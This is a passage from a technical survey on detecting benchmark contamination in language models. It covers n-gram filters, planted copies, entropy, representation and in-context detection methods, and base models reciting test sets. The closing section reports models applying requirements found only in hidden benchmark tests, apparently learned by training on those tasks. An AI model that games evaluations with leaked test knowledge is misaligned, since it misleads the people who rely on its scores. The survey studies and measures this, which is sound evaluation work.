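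A claim about recall needs supporting details too. *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), an Infosys report on a small coding model called Mify-Coder, describes an n-gram filter for exact and rewritten copies of benchmark problems and claims perfect recall and high precision. But the description of the filter gives no n-gram length, threshold or number of labelled pairs, so a reader can't tell how demanding the test was. If the test included only ten known copies, for example, a filter with a true recall of 74% would find all of them about one time in twenty.

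### Planting known copies

Developers can test a filter by adding copies themselves instead of searching for real leaks. Son and colleagues did this for ResearchMath-14K. They indexed the original and a self-contained rewrite of each of their 14,056 problems and compared them with 1,097 benchmark questions. After reducing every text to lower-case words and numbers, they found no shared 14-grams or 18-grams.

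They then added 71 of their own problems, word for word, to the list of benchmark questions. The search found all 71, with a containment of 100% at both lengths. This shows that the index and the matching code worked, which the finding of zero overlap could not show by itself because a broken program would have reported the same result.

The search at n = 14 could not have found even exact copies of the 19 benchmark questions with fewer than 14 words, and the search at n = 18 could not have found copies of the 51 with fewer than 18. Son and colleagues listed these questions as impossible to evaluate instead of counting them as clean, so the result of zero covers 1,078 questions at n = 14 and 1,046 at n = 18.

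The 71 planted copies came from the training data and had its formatting, so they could not reveal a problem in how the program reads a particular benchmark. A preprocessing error of this kind made Ai2's tool decon miss SQuAD v2. Planting questions from every benchmark into the training set, in their original format, would be more likely to expose such an error.

Verbatim copies also can't measure recall on rewordings, and Son and colleagues note that their search would not detect paraphrases or translations. These are the n-grams that their rule would match if someone planted each grade of overlap with the marble problem:

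| Planted version | Matching 14-grams | Matching 18-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 11 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| Copy with different formatting | 11 of 11 | 7 of 7 |
| Rewording about an urn | 0 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Variant with 8 red marbles | 7 of 11 | 3 of 7 |

A fuller test would measure each grade separately:

1. Choose about 100 problems at random from the benchmarks, including short ones.
2. Write a version of each problem for every grade of overlap. The rewordings should not come from the model that serves as the judge, and someone should solve them to confirm that the answers haven't changed.
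3. Insert the versions into a copy of the full training set, one grade at a time, and run the whole filter. Planting all the versions together would make them compete for places on a shortlist.
4. Report the share removed for each grade. If the filter removes 80 of 100 rewordings, the standard error is 4 percentage points.
5. Add unrelated problems on the same topics to measure false positives.

The removal rate for altered variants measures recall if the developer's definition of contamination includes them, and false positives if it doesn't. Xin's definition, for example, excluded variants whose answer had changed.

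Using the full training set also tests the retrieval step, which NVIDIA's test on artificial contamination largely left out.

### What a report must state

For someone else to repeat a check, the developer has to publish:

- **The benchmarks, with their versions and splits.** Son and colleagues used 126 ArXivMath problems from January to April 2026, while *Beyond Benchmarks* lists 103 for the same months. The name and dates alone evidently don't identify the set.
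- **The normalisation.** This includes the treatment of hyphens, LaTeX commands and mathematical operators.
- **The matching rule.** This includes the n-gram length, the embedding model, the number of candidates retrieved and every threshold. The report should also count the questions that were too short to check.
- **The judge's exact model and prompt.** A judge told to look for paraphrases will make different decisions from one told to look for shared methods.
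- **The items removed.** With their identifiers and the matching benchmark questions, a reader can look for false positives. A hash of the final training file lets others confirm that they have the same data.
- **The date of the check.** A search from April can't cover a benchmark that appeared in June.

A decontamination claim is easier to check when the cleaned set is published, because outsiders can then run a different filter on it. Many companies don't publish their reinforcement-learning problems, so outsiders can examine only the trained model.

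### Asking for a second solution

In October 2025, Tao and colleagues proposed Self-Critique, a test for leaks in reinforcement learning. It relies on their finding that when a model is asked for a different solution to a problem it was trained on, its new solution tends to be close to its first.

The test measures this with entropy, which describes how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. If the model gives possible next token v a probability p(v), the entropy at that point is:

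H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy is near 0 when one token is almost certain, and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The test has three steps:

1. The model solves the problem, always choosing its most probable next token, and the program records the entropy at every token.
2. The model receives the problem again with its first solution and an instruction to solve it differently. The program records the entropies of the second solution.
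3. The program computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, filling the shorter one with zeros, then multiplies the result by the shorter length divided by the longer.

Suppose the first solution has four tokens, with entropies 0, 0.69, 0 and 0.69, and the second has three, with entropies 0, 0.69 and 0. The cosine similarity is 0.71, and multiplying it by 3/4 gives a score of 0.53. A higher score means the model was uncertain at similar points in both solutions, which suggests it followed the same path.

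Tao and colleagues tested the method on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which they had split into training and held-out problems, and on two kinds of generated logic puzzle. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen leaked problem higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.50 for guessing).

Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 for a Qwen2.5 model and 0.64 for a DeepSeek model. Perplexity, an older signal based on the probability that a model assigns to a text, scored 0.51 and 0.53, little better than guessing.

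An AUC of 0.70 is too low to establish that a particular problem leaked. The estimates are also uncertain, because each AIME test compared 15 leaked problems with 15 clean ones. The AUC for Qwen was 0.72 on both exams, with a standard error of about 0.09 by a standard approximation.

Self-Critique's signal is harder to interpret when the model has already seen the problems in pre-training. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on half of the GSM8K test problems, many of which had probably appeared in its pre-training data. Self-Critique worked better when they kept only the problems that showed the least sign of earlier exposure, but not when they kept a random selection of the same size. The method may therefore be least useful for old benchmarks.

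The method needs token probabilities but not a model's internal states. Using only the three most probable tokens at each step works nearly as well as using 50. On AIME 2025, this change lowered the AUC from 0.716 to 0.702.

### Comparing internal representations

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, May 2026) examines the model's internal representations instead. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as lists of numbers. The method tests how these representations change when a question loses an important piece of information.

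For the marble problem, a program would first generate several similar questions. It would then replace an important detail in each one, such as the number of red marbles, with a blank. At every layer, it would measure:

- how far the representation moves when the detail disappears, compared with the similar questions;
- whether it moves in the same direction as theirs;
- how much the representation varies when the question with the blank is reworded.

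Gwak and colleagues expected a memorised question to react strongly to the missing detail but to vary little between rewordings. For the first measure, if S₀ is the distance for the original question, the score is:

(S₀ − mean distance for similar questions) / standard deviation for similar questions

The method compares all three measures with those of questions known to be clean, then averages the differences across the layers.

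The researchers tested it on three released models with public reinforcement-learning data. For each model, they took 30 olympiad-level problems from its training set and compared them with 30 problems from AIME 2026. These are the AUCs:

| Model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

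No method worked well on all three models. LaRA did best on LIMR, where it detected 46% of the training problems at a threshold meant to flag 5% of the clean ones. On the Olmo model, it detected 4%, no better than guessing.

The design also makes the higher scores hard to interpret. The training problems and the AIME 2026 problems come from different sources and years, so a detector could be responding to differences in style or difficulty. The older problems may also have appeared in pre-training data, whereas AIME 2026 is too recent. Tao and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by splitting a single exam into leaked and clean halves.

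LaRA requires access to a model's internal representations, so outsiders can't use it on a model available only through an online service. Wang, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that contamination tests can be fragile on reasoning models.

### Scoring a whole benchmark

Exposure to a whole data set is easier to detect than exposure to a single problem, because weak signals from many problems add up. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called CoDeC, which measures how the probability a model assigns to one example changes when another example from the same data set comes before it.

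For the marble problem, a program would compute the average log-probability of its tokens, first alone and then after another problem from the same benchmark. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra problem usually helps by showing the style and format. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the extra problem adds little and can disrupt the memorised text. The score is:

CoDeC score = examples whose average log-probability falls / all examples

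Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data, comparing data sets that the models had trained on with others published after training. Across all the models, CoDeC separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.9%, while the best of three older methods reached 89.6%. These figures are not comparable with those for Self-Critique and LaRA, which try to identify individual problems.

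The researchers also fine-tuned four models on chosen data sets, and in every case the CoDeC score for the data set rose above 90%. This is useful evidence because the test compares the same data set before and after training.

They treat a score above 80% as a warning sign, but not as proof that the benchmark was in the training data, because training on related material can also raise the score. For example, fine-tuning on some MMLU questions produced high scores on others the model had not seen. A model legitimately trained on the MATH training problems might likewise get a high score on MATH-500. Most unseen data sets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark.

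About 100 examples are enough for a stable score. The two AIME exams from one year together have only 30 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The main CoDeC experiments cover pre-training and fine-tuning, which both raise the probability of text in the training data. RLVR doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the question, so a low CoDeC score is only weak evidence that a reinforcement-learning set was clean.

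### Letting the model continue the test

If a model writes out benchmark questions that were not in its prompt, that is more direct evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tests four public base models for this on 20 benchmarks. It uses "benchleaking" to mean that test examples entered the training data.

The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model often writes more questions in the same format. A program compared these with every test-set question that wasn't in the prompt. Unlike the partial-question test, this method doesn't show the model any part of the question it has to reproduce.

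The study defines three levels of match:

| Level | What the model must reproduce |
|---|---|
| L1 | The complete question |
| L2 | The question and any answer options, passage or public examples |
| L3 | Everything in L2 and the reference answer or program |

Differences in capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase or an equivalent answer doesn't count. The main results use L3. These are the shares of some of the benchmarks that each base model reproduced:

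| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one HumanEval run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash answered a problem and then wrote out the next four in their original order, along with their reference programs. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". Neither chance nor general programming skill can plausibly explain this.

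The strict rule can miss a leak when a benchmark exists in several versions. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's questions, but its reference programs can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% of the question-and-program pairs.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also acknowledges that a result of zero is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. A model might have memorised separate MATH-500 problems from a forum without being able to recite them one after another. The output limit also varied from 256 to 4,096 tokens, so the models had more room to reproduce some benchmarks than others.

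All four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, but the study doesn't count these matches as evidence of leakage. The benchmark is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that sees one sentence can often work out the other.

### How much of a score depends on the matches?

To show how much the scores depend on leaked examples, the study marks every matched example as wrong but still counts it in the total. It calls the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo's fell by 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and Hy3's by 1.3.

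This calculation also removes credit for the WinoGrande matches, although they aren't evidence of leakage. They account for about a third of the drops for DeepSeek and Hy3. Restoring that credit would not change the ranking.

The Anti-Hack score is too harsh to serve as an estimate of ability, because a model might have solved some of the matched examples without having seen them. The published figures allow a more informative comparison, between ERNIE's accuracy on the examples it reproduced and on the rest:

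| Benchmark | Accuracy on matched examples | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 100% (6 problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 92% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% |

The gap is large only for GPQA-Main. ERNIE scored 50% on the remaining questions, close to the other three models' scores of 48% to 51% on the whole benchmark. On OpenBookQA, the model did almost as well on the questions it didn't reproduce as on those it did. The comparison is imperfect because the matched questions may be easier and the model may have memorised others without reciting them.

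### Hidden test rules

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats two tests of models after post-training. The first uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could come from training on the original tasks or close copies, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

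The second test checks whether a model's output includes requirements that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a four-part harmonisation, but its instructions give no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list the task's instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the judge found possible hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi-K3. Asking for a list may encourage a model to invent plausible rules, so the results from normal work are more convincing.

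A model could gain such knowledge without reading the test files, by practising on the tasks under RLVR and earning rewards for solutions that followed the hidden rules. It might also guess a common convention, such as the usual range of a soprano. Schaeffer and Räuker, who designed the test, checked for guessing by editing a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule, whereas a model that had only guessed a convention should have followed the new instruction.
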